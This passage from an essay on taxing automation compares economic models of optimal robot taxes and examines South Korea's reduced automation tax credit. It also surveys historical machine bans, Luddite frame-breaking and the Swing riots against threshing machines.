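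Lehr and Restrepo give the two-year tariff cut as 37.5% in their introduction and as 45 percentage points in their detailed account. The second figure is closer to the tariff levels they report. Imports rose from 10% of GDP in 1989 to 15% in 1993. In the industries that lost protection, wages fell by about 1% for every 10 percentage points cut from the tariff. From this, Lehr and Restrepo infer that only about 3% of the affected workers moved to other industries each year.

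In the model, Colombia should have kept tariffs at a quarter of their initial level ten years after the reform began. The calculation covers only protection above the 25% that Colombia kept anyway, and this extra protection comes to about 40%. The best policy is gradual but starts with a very large cut, lowering the extra protection at once to between 6% and 14%, and then to between 1% and 5% by 2020.

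The speed Colombia chose for its reform would have been right if 20% of the affected workers had moved each year, which would have meant half left within three and a half years. At 3% a year, half take 23 years to leave. The affected workers, 3.4% of the workforce, lost between 10% and 12% of their welfare. The slower reform would have reduced that loss by 1 or 2 percentage points and everyone else's 2.4% gain by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

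The model leaves out the Colombian government's reasons for cutting tariffs quickly. The government worried that firms wouldn't bother to restructure if tariffs came down slowly, and that a later government might stop the cuts halfway. If that was likely, a fast reform could have been the better choice even if all of Lehr and Restrepo's figures are right. An automation tax carries the opposite political risk, since a government may introduce it as temporary and never remove it.

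### What one more robot does to wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, set the tax without modelling which workers move where. They base it on how one more robot changes the gaps between high and low wages, which economists can try to measure directly. Their formula doesn't require knowing what the robot does or how work is divided between people and machines.

Costinot and Werning imagine raising the robot tax slightly while adjusting income tax so that people at every level of the wage distribution stay exactly as well off as before. If the government has money left over, the robot tax was too low, because the government could share out the surplus and make everyone better off. The surplus comes from well-paid people like the engineer on $80 an hour, who have less reason to cut their hours when wage gaps narrow, so they work more and pay more tax. With this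 approach, Costinot and Werning don't have to decide how much a society should care about equality, because the existing income tax already reflects a view on that.

Costinot and Werning estimated the effect on wages using Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's study of American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. According to Dizikes (2022), *Should we tax robots?*, the study found that each extra robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4%, and that each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers. Dizikes reports that Costinot and Werning recommend a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, or at most $3,700 on a $100,000 machine. Werning told him that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

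That range probably goes back to the 2018 working paper. An April 2022 draft has a main estimate of 4.28% and alternatives from about 3.8% to 6.4%. The highest comes from assuming that people don't work more when their wages rise. The tax would raise very little money at any of these rates, so the difference between the versions matters less than it may seem. In 2007 American workers earned 245 times as much as firms spent on robots, so a 4.28% tax would have raised about $9 for every $50,000 of wages.

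Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may shrink as automation goes further, even though robots have by then done more to widen inequality. This is because the tax depends on the harm from one more robot, not the total harm. Costinot told Dizikes that in an economy already full of robots, an additional one "matters less and less for inequality". For example, if the first thousand robots widen a wage gap by 4% and the next thousand widen it by another 2%, the total harm has grown but the harm per additional robot has halved.

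The proof covers only a simple economy with one kind of machine, which helps well-paid workers most. The result could fail if later machines took over different work from earlier ones. Adding another box-packing robot to a warehouse already full of them may do little further damage to wages, but the first machine that can drive a lorry could do a lot.

Their simulations also help explain why some people arrive at much higher taxes. If the government sets income tax as well as it can, the best tax on machines stays between zero and 5.4%, however much the government cares about the poor. If income tax is stuck at a flat 27%, a government that cares only about the poorest should tax machines at 126%, while one that doesn't value equality for its own sake should subsidise them by 11%. In that case, improving the income tax does far more good than taxing machines, though a legislature that refuses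 to change income tax might also refuse to tax machines at 126%.

### A tax that ends with a generation

Guerreiro and colleagues tie the tax to the working lives of particular people. In their model, everyone chooses routine or non-routine work before starting a career and can never switch. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. As robots get cheaper, wages in routine work keep falling, and eventually nobody enters it.

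People already in routine work when the policy begins, in 2018, cannot retrain, so the government can help them without discouraging anyone from learning new skills. But if it helps future routine workers as generously, more young people will choose work that is about to disappear. The best policy therefore taxes robots while the older generations are still working, but leaves a wide gap between routine and non-routine pay for the young.

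Guerreiro and colleagues put the best robot tax at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028, 0.6% in the decade from 2038 and zero after that. They estimate that American taxes on equipment, after the 2017 reform, already amounted to a 1.8% tax on robot purchases. On that basis, the United States should have nearly tripled its robot tax in 2018, but should lower it to less than 1.8% by the late 2030s.

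In their model, the tax is worthwhile only because it supports the pay of people who can't move. They reject the popular argument, made by Bill Gates in 2017, for taxing robots to replace the tax that workers stop paying, because automation in the model raises output and total tax revenue.

A government would find it hard to keep to the schedule. In 2048, when the tax is supposed to be gone, there may still be people in routine work who chose it as young adults. By then they can't retrain either, and helping them would no longer affect their choice of work, so the government would be tempted to tax robots again. Young people who foresee this have less reason to avoid routine work. The policy works only if young people believe the government will let the tax lapse while some voters still want it.

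### Why the answers differ

| | Who loses | How long they are exposed | Best tax | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | People in jobs that machines can do, 28% of workers | Until they move or retire | 7.5–10% at first | Fades over decades, to 1% by 2020 in the fastest case |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Routine workers who chose their work before 2018 | Until they retire | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | After thirty years |
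| Costinot and Werning | Lower-paid people in general | No limit | 1–3.7%, or about 3.8–6.4% in the 2022 draft | No date, but may shrink as robots spread |

The tax's end date follows almost directly from how long workers are exposed to automation. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers gradually leave disrupted jobs, so the tax fades, as it does in Beraja and Zorzi's. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, workers stay in those jobs until they retire, so the tax ends when the last of them does. Costinot and Werning compare wage levels and do not follow individual workers, so their calculation gives no reason for the tax to end over time.

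The recommended tax on Chinese imports depends heavily on whose losses are considered. Lehr and Restrepo recommend a tax of 5% to 10% in the 1990s, while Costinot and Werning recommend at most about 0.1%, according to the range Dizikes reports. Both start from research on the same surge in trade. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the workers hit hardest were only 1.6% of the American workforce, but they lost around a tenth of their lifetime welfare, which makes a tax designed for them worthwhile. The imports affected the overall wage distribution much less, and their volume was so large that the harm per dollar of imports was tiny. Lehr and Restrepo's figure makes more sense if the main concern is a few people losing their livelihoods, and Costinot and Werning's if it is inequality in general.

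The height of the tax also depends on what else the government can do. Guerreiro and colleagues' tax is lower than Lehr and Restrepo's, even though their workers can never move, which alone might call for a higher one. This is at least partly because they let the government redesign income tax at the same time, and income tax can then do much of what the automation tax would otherwise have to do. Lehr and Restrepo's main estimates leave this out. When they add a safety net that replaces 17% of lost income, about what they think the United States provides, their tax becomes smaller and ends sooner.

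In Lehr and Restrepo's model and in Guerreiro and colleagues', young people can enter undisrupted or non-routine work, and machines do not take over that work. If machines later did, a new group of workers would be stuck, and the argument for a temporary tax would apply again. After several such waves, a tax meant to be temporary could last as long as a permanent one, and it would have to fall on different machines each time.

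None of these taxes would delay lower prices for long. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the cost of automating routine work fell by an average of about 1.4% a year between 1986 and 2007. At that pace, firms facing a 10% tax would reach any given price almost seven years later than they would without it. A 5.1% tax would delay them by three and a half years, and a 1% tax by about eight months. If the price of a technology halved every year, a 10% tax would delay them by about seven weeks.

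## Do taxes and tax breaks change how fast firms automate?

### How long a tax delays a machine

If machines get cheaper every year, a tax only postpones the date when they start to cost less than workers. Suppose the cost of a machine falls at a rate *g* a year and the government adds a tax of *t*. The firm has to wait until the cost has fallen enough to cancel out the tax, and the wait in years is

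delay = ln(1 + *t*) / *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If costs fall 5% a year, a 10% tax buys 0.0953 / 0.05, or about 1.9 years. Other combinations give these delays:

| | 2% tax | 10% tax | 30% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fall 2% a year | 1.0 years | 4.8 years | 13.1 years |
| Costs fall 5% a year | 0.4 years | 1.9 years | 5.2 years |
| Costs fall 20% a year | 0.1 years | 0.5 years | 1.3 years |

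The actual delay is often shorter. If pay grows 3% a year while the machine's cost falls 5%, the gap closes at 8% a year and a 10% tax delays the purchase by only 1.2 years. A robot also needs fitting, programming and safety fencing. If the tax applies only to the robot, and the robot is a third of the total cost, the total rises by 3.3%. Even with flat pay, the delay is then about eight months. A firm that can replace $100 of wages with a $60 machine won't wait at all, because the machine is still worth buying at the taxed price of $66.

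A short delay can cause a steep fall in purchases. If an industry buys 1,000 robots a year and a tax sets every purchase back by five months, it buys only about 580 in the first year, a fall of 42%. After that it buys 1,000 a year again and stays about 420 robots behind where it would have been. Researchers usually have figures for yearly purchases, which can make a tax look more powerful than it is.

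Firms also time their purchases around expected tax changes. Suppose a $100,000 machine would save a firm $30,000 a year, and a temporary 10% tax applies to it. The tax is $10,000, which the machine would save in four months, so the firm will wait if the tax expires sooner than that. Sales then slump before the tax ends and jump afterwards, even if the tax has little effect over a longer period.

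### South Korea's smaller tax credit

Economists have had almost no robot taxes to study, so some have looked at a South Korean tax break that became less generous. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects on robots, investment and jobs. A later version of this research is a chapter of *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026).

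From 2002, Korean firms could subtract part of the price of automated equipment from their corporate tax bill. The credit covered industrial robots as well as design computers, automatic warehouses and chip-making machinery. In 2018 the government cut it by two percentage points for medium-sized and large firms, so a medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on eligible equipment saved $3,000 in tax instead of $5,000. The government temporarily raised the credit in 2020.

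| | 2017 | 2018–2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Medium-sized firms | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Large firms | 3% | 1% | 2% |

Some accounts misstate the size of the cut. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes robot taxes, says the rate for large firms fell from 7% to 3%, which is twice the actual cut. This error makes firms look about half as sensitive to the price of robots as the study implies. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) gives the correct rates.

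Newspapers called the change a robot tax. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, reported before the change took effect that it might help slow automation. The Korean think tank CFE (2022) considers this a misunderstanding, because the government was trimming tax breaks in general. A new administration took office in May 2017 and wanted big companies to pay more. It also cut the credits for safety equipment and for large firms' research. The government's motive should make no difference to a firm deciding whether to buy a robot, since the robot costs more either way. But because several tax breaks shrank together, it is harder to tell which of them changed firms' behaviour.

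Holtmann and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar unaffected group, so that anything that happens to both cancels out. They first compared Korean industries with the same industries in Japan between 2014 and 2021, using robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. After the reform, Korean industries installed 28% fewer robots relative to their Japanese counterparts, or 30% according to the detailed results. They also compared Korean industries with one another and found that installations fell by about 76% in industries where a large share of firms had lost part of the credit, relative to industries where few had.

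The federation doesn't publish robot purchases by individual firms, so the researchers measured total investment instead, using the accounts of about 2,500 Korean companies. They compared firms that lost part of the credit with similar firms that kept all of it. Firms of the same size could be treated differently because a firm that belongs to a large business group does not count as small. The firms that lost part of the credit cut their yearly investment by about 3 percentage points of total assets relative to the others.

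The cash-poor firms made all of that cut. The researchers identified them mainly by age and size, because young and small firms usually find it harder to borrow. These firms reduced investment by 5 to 5.5 points and did not hire more people. Older and larger firms invested as much as before, apparently in other things, and increased their workforce by about 4%. Splitting the firms by how much cash they held gave similar results.

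Employment at affected firms as a whole did not clearly change. The best estimate is a 2% rise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1% fall to a 5% rise. Holtmann and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 2025 version that affected firms had increased employment, but in the 2026 version they claim this only for cash-rich firms. Even the difference between cash-rich and cash-poor firms is uncertain, because the estimated rises of 4% and about 2% are well within the margin of error of each other.

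Kang, Lee and Quach studied the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024). According to Braun, they found that employment rose by about 3.8% in firms with yearly revenue of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), while earnings per worker fell. Braun and co-authors found something similar in the cash-rich firms, whose wage bills rose much less than their headcounts. Average pay can fall without anyone taking a pay cut. If a firm with 100 workers hires four more at half the usual wage, its average pay falls by about 2%, but no existing worker earns less. The new workers gain if they would otherwise have been unemployed or in worse jobs, but neither study followed them.

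### Can a 2% price change cut robot purchases by 28%?

Before the reform, a medium-sized firm paid 95 cents for each dollar of equipment after the tax credit. After the reform, it paid 97 cents, or 2.1% more. If that increase caused a 28% fall in installations, firms cut installations by about 13% for every 1% rise in price, which would make them more sensitive to price than almost all other buyers.

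The ratio falls to about 11 to 1 after allowing for the depreciation deductions that firms also get. In an example from Braun, these deductions are worth about $19,500 on a $100,000 machine at a tax rate of 24%, so the firm's net cost rose from about $75,500 to $77,500, or 2.6%. Braun and co-authors defend the size of their estimate by comparing it with earlier research on tax breaks. In one such study, Eichfelder and colleagues found that investment fell by 17% to 20% when firms could no longer deduct an extra 40% of the price in the first year. Losing that deduction would raise the net cost in Braun's example by 2.3%, a ratio of 7 or 9 to 1. If Korean firms had reacted as strongly as the firms in Eichfelder's study, robot installations would have fallen by about a fifth.

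The Korean estimate is also very imprecise. The 95% confidence range for the comparison with Japan runs from a 3% fall to a 50% fall. When the researchers used a different statistical method on the same data, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

Delayed purchases could explain part of a large fall in installations. Having 28% fewer installations over the four years from 2018 to 2021 equals losing a little more than one year's worth of robots. By the delay formula, a 2.6% rise in cost would delay purchases by that long if machines got 2.3% cheaper each year relative to workers, which is a plausible rate. At 5% a year, the delay would be about six months, and installations would be about 13% lower on average over the four years. But a simple delay should cause a steep fall and then a recovery, and the gap between Korea and Japan persisted.

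Firms also had reasons to move purchases from one year to another. Korean installations were already falling in 2017, which does not fit well with firms hurrying to buy robots between the announcement of the cut that year and January 2018. Such a rush would have made the later fall look worse than it was. Timing is more of a problem at the end of the period. According to Samil PwC's *Tax News Flash* (2019), the government proposed in July 2019 to raise the credit from the following January, which gave firms a reason to wait. Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020) reports that the increase applied throughout 2020 for large firms and until the end of 2021 for the rest.

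Medium-sized firms were therefore back at their 2017 rate for half of the years that Holtmann and colleagues count as after the cut. Large firms had recovered half of what they had lost. If the credit were the main reason for the gap with Japan, the gap should have narrowed noticeably from 2020. The comparison among Korean firms is more reliable, because the credit for small firms rose too and larger firms remained at a disadvantage.

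A slump in Korean industry probably caused some of the fall. In July 2019 the television reporter Seo Eun-kyung noted that equipment investment and construction had been shrinking since the second quarter of 2018. The automation credit did not cover construction, so something else must have been discouraging firms. Memory-chip prices had begun to fall in 2018 after a long boom, and electronics companies are among Korea's biggest buyers of robots. Jeong and Jo's *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* describes Korean adoption as concentrated in large electronics and car firms. One industry installed nearly 17,000 robots in a single year, so the national total could drop noticeably once a few companies had finished building their factories.

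This matters most for the 76% fall. Industries dominated by large firms lost more of the credit and may also have suffered more from the slump, and a comparison among Korean industries cannot separate the two effects. If losing the credit alone had caused the fall, the response would be almost 30 to 1, which is hard to believe.

Comparing each Korean industry with the same industry in Japan controls for a worldwide electronics slump only if the slump hits both countries equally. Korea's electronics industry depends heavily on memory chips and screens, while Japan's makes more components and machinery. In 2018, by the International Federation of Robotics' count at the time, robot installations fell by about 5% in Korea and rose by about 20% in Japan, so most of the first-year gap came from a boom in Japan. Japan also restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to Korea in July 2019, which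 gave Korean manufacturers another reason to delay new factories.

Japan had a similar tax credit for productivity-enhancing equipment from 2014 until March 2017. If tax credits have a strong effect, losing this one should have held back robot purchases in Japan and made the Korean fall look too small by comparison. Yet Japanese firms bought far more robots the year after it ended. Tax credits may still matter, but ordinary swings in investment can easily hide the effect of a price change of a few per cent.

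The comparison between firms doesn't depend on Japan, but it has other problems. The average firm in the sample invests 6% of its assets each year, so a firm with $10 million in assets would invest $600,000 and lose only $12,000 from the smaller credit even if every purchase qualified. According to the study, such a firm cut its investment by about $280,000, or $23 for every dollar of credit it lost. A shortage of cash could hardly explain so large a cut. Only about a quarter of large firms claimed the credit, though they may have been the ones that invested most. More likely, firms in large business groups were also reacting to the other tax changes, or to a government that was openly trying to rein them in.

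The profit figures present a similar difficulty. The cash-rich firms' operating profits rose by almost a fifth relative to unaffected firms, which Braun and co-authors take as a sign that the old credit had led the cash-rich firms to buy too many robots. The credit could have done this only on a small scale. A 5% credit can make it worthwhile for a firm to buy a $100,000 machine that loses it up to $5,000 before tax. Lowering the credit to 3% stops only the purchases that would have lost between $3,000 and $5,000. Avoiding such small losses on a few machines cannot raise a firm's profits by a fifth. These firms were probably doing well for some other reason, which might also explain why they hired more people.

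Two Korean labour policies could also have affected hiring. The government raised the minimum wage by 16% in 2018 and another 11% in 2019. Small firms employ more people near the minimum wage, so they had more reason to automate and less reason to hire. Small firms were also the comparison group, so larger firms would have seemed, by comparison, to buy fewer machines and take on more workers even if the tax credit had no effect. Korea also lowered the limit on weekly working hours from 68 to 52 in 2018, starting with employers of 300 people or more, as the IMF notes. Those firms needed more workers to cover the same hours and could pay each of them less. Holtmann and colleagues compared firms of similar size, which should remove much of this effect. Kang, Lee and Quach relied largely on revenue thresholds, so the effect is a more serious concern for their finding that firms employed more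 workers at lower earnings.

The smaller credit probably reduced robot purchases, since the estimates all show a fall despite their different weaknesses. A fall of 10% to 20% would fit the delay formula and other research on tax breaks better than one of 28%. But the reform did not come close to stopping automation. In 2021 Korea had 1,000 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than any other country.

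### Tax breaks that sped automation up

If making machines more expensive slows automation, making them cheaper should speed it up. Japan's tax credit seems to have done so. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found in *Robots on Sale* that eligible firms adopted more robots. They also found that employment did not fall at firms that installed robots, and that it rose significantly one to three years later, along with sales.

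The finding on adoption is stronger than the finding on jobs because government rules determined which firms qualified for the credit, while each firm decided for itself whether to buy a robot. Firms often buy machines because they have new orders and expect to grow, and those firms might have hired people anyway. A 2024 paper in a Bank of Korea journal reached the opposite result on jobs, finding that Korean firms with robots employed about 2% fewer people than firms without them, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*.

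A Finnish subsidy for new technology allows a better comparison, because some firms applied but did not get the money. In *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri found that the subsidy led manufacturers to invest much more in technology and employ more people, but did not change the mix of skills in their workforces. Braun notes that firms used the machines to make new kinds of products rather than the same products with fewer workers. A metalworking shop, for instance, might buy a computer-controlled cutter to make parts it could not make by hand.

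In the United States, the main tax break for equipment is accelerated depreciation. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), Curtis and colleagues compared manufacturing plants that benefited more from it with plants that benefited less. The plants that benefited more increased investment and employment but did not raise average pay. This is consistent with county-level research by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, who also worked on the plant study.

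A machine's effect on jobs depends on how much sales grow, as Sismondi argued about stockings. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chairs a month with 100 workers, and a new machine cuts the workers needed to 80. If lower prices increase sales by 10%, the factory needs 88 workers and 12 lose their jobs. If sales increase by 30%, it needs 104 and hires four more. A tax on the machine would save 12 jobs in the first case and prevent four new ones in the second. This is why employment can rise after a government grants a tax break in Finland or the United States, and also after one removes a tax break in Korea.

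However, a growing factory may be taking customers from its rivals. If all 300 extra chairs replace ones that rivals used to make by hand, those rivals need 30 fewer workers, so the industry loses 26 jobs even though the factory with the machine has hired four people. The Japanese, Finnish and American plant studies mostly measure what happens inside the firms that get the machines, so they could miss such losses. The county figures include only nearby rivals. In Korea, small firms that kept the full credit may have won business from larger firms that lost part of it, which would make the effect of the cut look larger than it was.

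These tax breaks also cover far more than automation. American firms can use accelerated depreciation for lorries, hand tools and office furniture, most of which need people to use them. A tax only on machines that replace workers could affect jobs very differently from withdrawing such a broad tax break.

*Automation and Taxation* (2021), a study of European countries, reports no evidence that tax changes drove excessive automation. This is compatible with the other findings if the European tax changes were small or affected many kinds of investment at once.

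Total employment figures can also hide job losses among the workers most exposed to automation. Tuzel and Zhang, in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (2021), studied American states that adopted accelerated depreciation for some firms but not others. Eligible firms bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers but cut routine jobs.

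## Did early bans and machine-breaking slow the machines?

A firm can pay a tax and automate anyway. Before about 1800, European governments that wanted to protect workers from a machine more often banned it than taxed it, and workers sometimes broke machines that governments allowed. Bans and machine-breaking could each keep a machine out of a town or county for ten years or more, but they rarely kept a very profitable one out of a whole country.

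### Early bans

In 1552 the English Parliament outlawed gig mills, which used rollers set with teasels to raise the nap on woollen cloth, a job otherwise done by hand. The act's wording concerns badly made cloth, not jobs, though cloth workers later relied on it to defend their work. Nobody enforced it consistently. Clothiers in Gloucestershire used gig mills for much of the eighteenth century, while workers in neighbouring Wiltshire kept most of them out by other means. The historian Carl Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that a crowd destroyed a Wiltshire mill in 1767, and that in 1795 a prosecution failed against a man who had put up an experimental one near Marlborough. The same act applied in both counties, so it can't explain the difference between them. Parliament repealed it in 1809, along with other old rules for the woollen trade.

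The most famous early ban on a machine was probably at most a refused patent. William Lee, a Nottinghamshire clergyman, built a frame for knitting stockings in 1589. In the usual story, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because his machine would turn hand knitters into beggars. The speech in which she gives this reason appears in Gravenor Henson's 1831 history of the trade, but historians have not found it in any record from her reign. Lee does seem to have gone without royal support, and he took his frames to France. A patent is a monopoly, so refusing one left everybody in England free to build the machine. If the refusal happened, it discouraged inventors more than users. Frames spread anyway, and Oliver Cromwell gave the framework knitters a charter in 1657.

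Cities and emperors banned the ribbon loom, on which one person could weave several ribbons at once. Karl Marx listed the cases in *Capital* (1867), including a story that the council of Danzig had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned in the late sixteenth century. Marx took the story from an Italian abbot, Secondo Lancellotti, who published it in Venice about fifty years after the supposed murder, and it may well be a legend. The later bans are better documented. Ribbon weavers in Leiden rioted until the town prohibited the loom, and the Dutch States General restricted it several times before permitting it under conditions in 1661. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685. Emperor Charles VI renewed the ban in 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

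The emperor's renewal of the ban suggests that not everyone obeyed it. Still, the ban probably slowed adoption in towns where guilds were strong enough to enforce it. Some of the work went elsewhere. Merchants in Basel, outside the emperor's control, brought the loom from the Netherlands in the 1660s, and the city built up one of Europe's largest ribbon industries. Ricardo later warned that discouraging machinery at home would send work abroad.

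### Machine-breaking before the Luddites

In 1675, silk weavers in Spitalfields, London, spent four days breaking and burning looms. They complained that the looms let one man do the work of nearly twenty. Griffin calls this the first major recorded act of machine-breaking in England.

People broke machines for at least two reasons. Some wanted to get rid of a machine that did their work. Others broke whatever was expensive to force an employer to raise pay, which the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot". Miners on strike near Newcastle in 1789 smashed pumping engines at several pits. The engines had not replaced any miners, and without them the deep pits would have flooded. Counting broken machines therefore exaggerates how much workers opposed automation.

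Where workers did oppose a machine, they could delay it for years. These cases come from Griffin and from Horn's *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005). The spinning jenny, which appears twice, spun several threads at once.

| Attacks | Machine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lancashire, 1768–69 | Spinning jenny | Workers soon accepted it |
| Somerset, 1776 and 1781 | Spinning jenny | Did not spread widely until the late 1780s |
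| Leicester, 1787 | Mechanised spinning | Stayed away for about a generation |
| Wiltshire, 1799–1802 | Gig mill | Did not return until after 1815 |

Resistance to the spinning jenny was shorter-lived in Lancashire because the cotton industry was growing fast enough to employ the workers the machine displaced. This fits Sismondi's view that a machine's effect on workers depends on the market for its product. Resistance also depended on whether workers had other tasks. In Yorkshire's small workshops, preparing wool for spinning was one of several jobs, so workers still had plenty to do when a machine took it over, whereas West Country specialists had no other work and fought the same machine much harder.

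Resistance in one place could drive machines to another. James Hargreaves, who invented the jenny, moved to Nottinghamshire after crowds in Lancashire broke his machines. The West Country's woollen industry, where resistance had kept machines out most successfully, was already losing business to Yorkshire. Slow mechanisation may have contributed to that decline, but Yorkshire also had cheap coal and made cheaper kinds of cloth. It is also hard to say how fast the machines would have spread without the attacks, because clothiers with falling sales had less reason to buy them.

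### The Luddites

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a possibly fictional apprentice who was supposed to have smashed a stocking frame in Leicestershire in 1779. Their movement began in Nottinghamshire in early 1811, among people who had worked on stocking frames all their lives. The frame itself was more than two hundred years old. Knitters objected to the way hosiers were using it, and they asked for:

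- higher payments for each piece of work;
- an end to hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship;
- an end to "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of knitted cloth;
- wages in cash instead of goods.

At first, protesters only removed small parts from the frames and left them in churches as leverage. When the hosiers made no concessions, crowds began breaking frames, including about 60 on one night in March 1811. Hosiers then agreed to restore the old rates, and the attacks mostly stopped. They resumed in the autumn, when trade was worse and more hosiers were using wide frames, on which they could employ women at lower wages. In November a group fought its way into a hosier's house at Bulwell, and one attacker was shot dead. The group destroyed all the wide frames but left the ordinary ones alone.

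In Yorkshire, Luddites attacked a machine that replaced people more directly. Croppers trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and the shearing frame did the same work but required far less skill. Early in 1812, croppers around Huddersfield and Leeds destroyed so many frames that within weeks few were running outside the largest mills. They had less success against those mills. In April, soldiers at William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds drove off an attack, and two Luddites died. Soon afterwards, croppers murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked factories that used power looms, but they also rioted over food prices and demanded political reform.

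The government sent 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts. Horn points out that the Duke of Wellington began his campaign in Portugal and Spain four years earlier with fewer than 10,000. Parliament made breaking frames punishable by death. The maximum sentence had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Smaller waves of frame-breaking continued in the Midlands until early 1817.

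In the Midlands, Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 stocking frames, or 4%. Their gains came from bargaining, which led some hosiers to pay more and stop making cut-ups for a while. But other hosiers broke the agreements, and those who kept them were soon paying more than their competitors.

The croppers stopped many shearing frames in 1812, but not for long. In a petition to Parliament quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), they reported that the number of shears worked by machinery in Yorkshire had risen from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work, 1,445 had only part-time work, and 763 were fully employed. The petitioners had reason to exaggerate because they wanted help, but they are unlikely to have exaggerated enough to hide a successful campaign against the machine.

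The power loom also kept spreading. Edward Baines, a Leeds newspaper editor, estimated in 1835 that Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and 55,500 in 1829. Crowds in Lancashire smashed about 1,000 in 1826, in a larger outbreak than in 1812, but mill owners must have been installing several times that number a year. Earlier violence may have slowed adoption more. Horn cites the economist Alessandro Nuvolari, who considers the 1792 burning of a Manchester factory with 24 power looms the main reason that weavers' employers adopted the machine so late. But the loom of 1792 also worked badly, which would have discouraged buyers even without the fire.

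### The Swing riots

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Farm workers had always threshed by hand in winter, beating the crop with a flail, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let each person thresh about five times as much, and farmers could employ women and boys to feed it. By the end of the year riots had spread across southern and eastern England. Some rioters signed threatening letters "Swing", probably after the swinging part of the flail.

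For years historians relied on a count of 1,475 incidents that Hobsbawm and George Rudé published in 1969. Local researchers have since found 3,283, according to *Captain Swing: A Retrospect* (Randall, 2009). Of these, 1,292 were cases of arson and 539, fewer than one in six, were attacks on threshing machines. Rioters also demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes, the payments farmers owed the church.

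The machines may not have caused the unrest. The harvest had been poor, revolution had just broken out in France, and many labourers had lost the common land where they used to graze a cow. In West Sussex, rioters broke threshing machines nearly forty years after the first one had arrived in the area. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, such as farm sale notices, and added machines recorded in official surveys of agriculture. They then compared the locations of the machines and the riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded threshing machine and in 26.1% of parishes with at least one.

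This comparison could overstate or understate the effect. Large farms with many discontented labourers may have been more likely to have both machines and riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide some of the effect.

Caprettini and Voth avoided this problem by comparing parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and British farmers found it hard to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Expected unrest could not have changed the soil. If soil affected riots only by making the machines more or less useful, then the machines must have caused the difference in riots.

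The main doubt is whether soil could have affected riots in some other way, for instance because wheat farms left more people idle in winter. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with heavy soil had about the same share of farm workers and level of poor relief as others, and no less unrest before 1830. The comparison of earlier unrest is a limited check, because they found only 679 incidents in newspapers from the previous seven decades, spread over thousands of parishes. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it likely that threshing machines were an important cause of the riots.

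The size of the effect is less certain. With the soil method, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional machine caused about 6.5 riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. Most of that gap may arise because the newspaper data miss many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of those parishes, about a ninth. If each recorded machine stands for nine real ones, the soil method implies around 0.7 riots per machine, a much more plausible figure.

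Riots were less closely linked to machines where workers had other options. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link was a third as strong as in the more distant half. A labourer near a growing town could leave for a job there, while one far away had to find winter work in the parish or live on poor relief. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

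### How long did threshing machines stay away?

Hobsbawm and Rudé believed that the Swing rioters had won, because threshing machines "did not return on the old scale", and they judged Swing the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Griffin agrees that in many districts the machines did not come back into general use until the early 1840s, while Horn puts the delay in most of southern England at a generation or more. Horn also writes that labourers destroyed thousands of machines, but this is hard to reconcile with Caprettini and Voth's newer count of attacks on 514 machines in the second half of 1830, when the riots were at their height.

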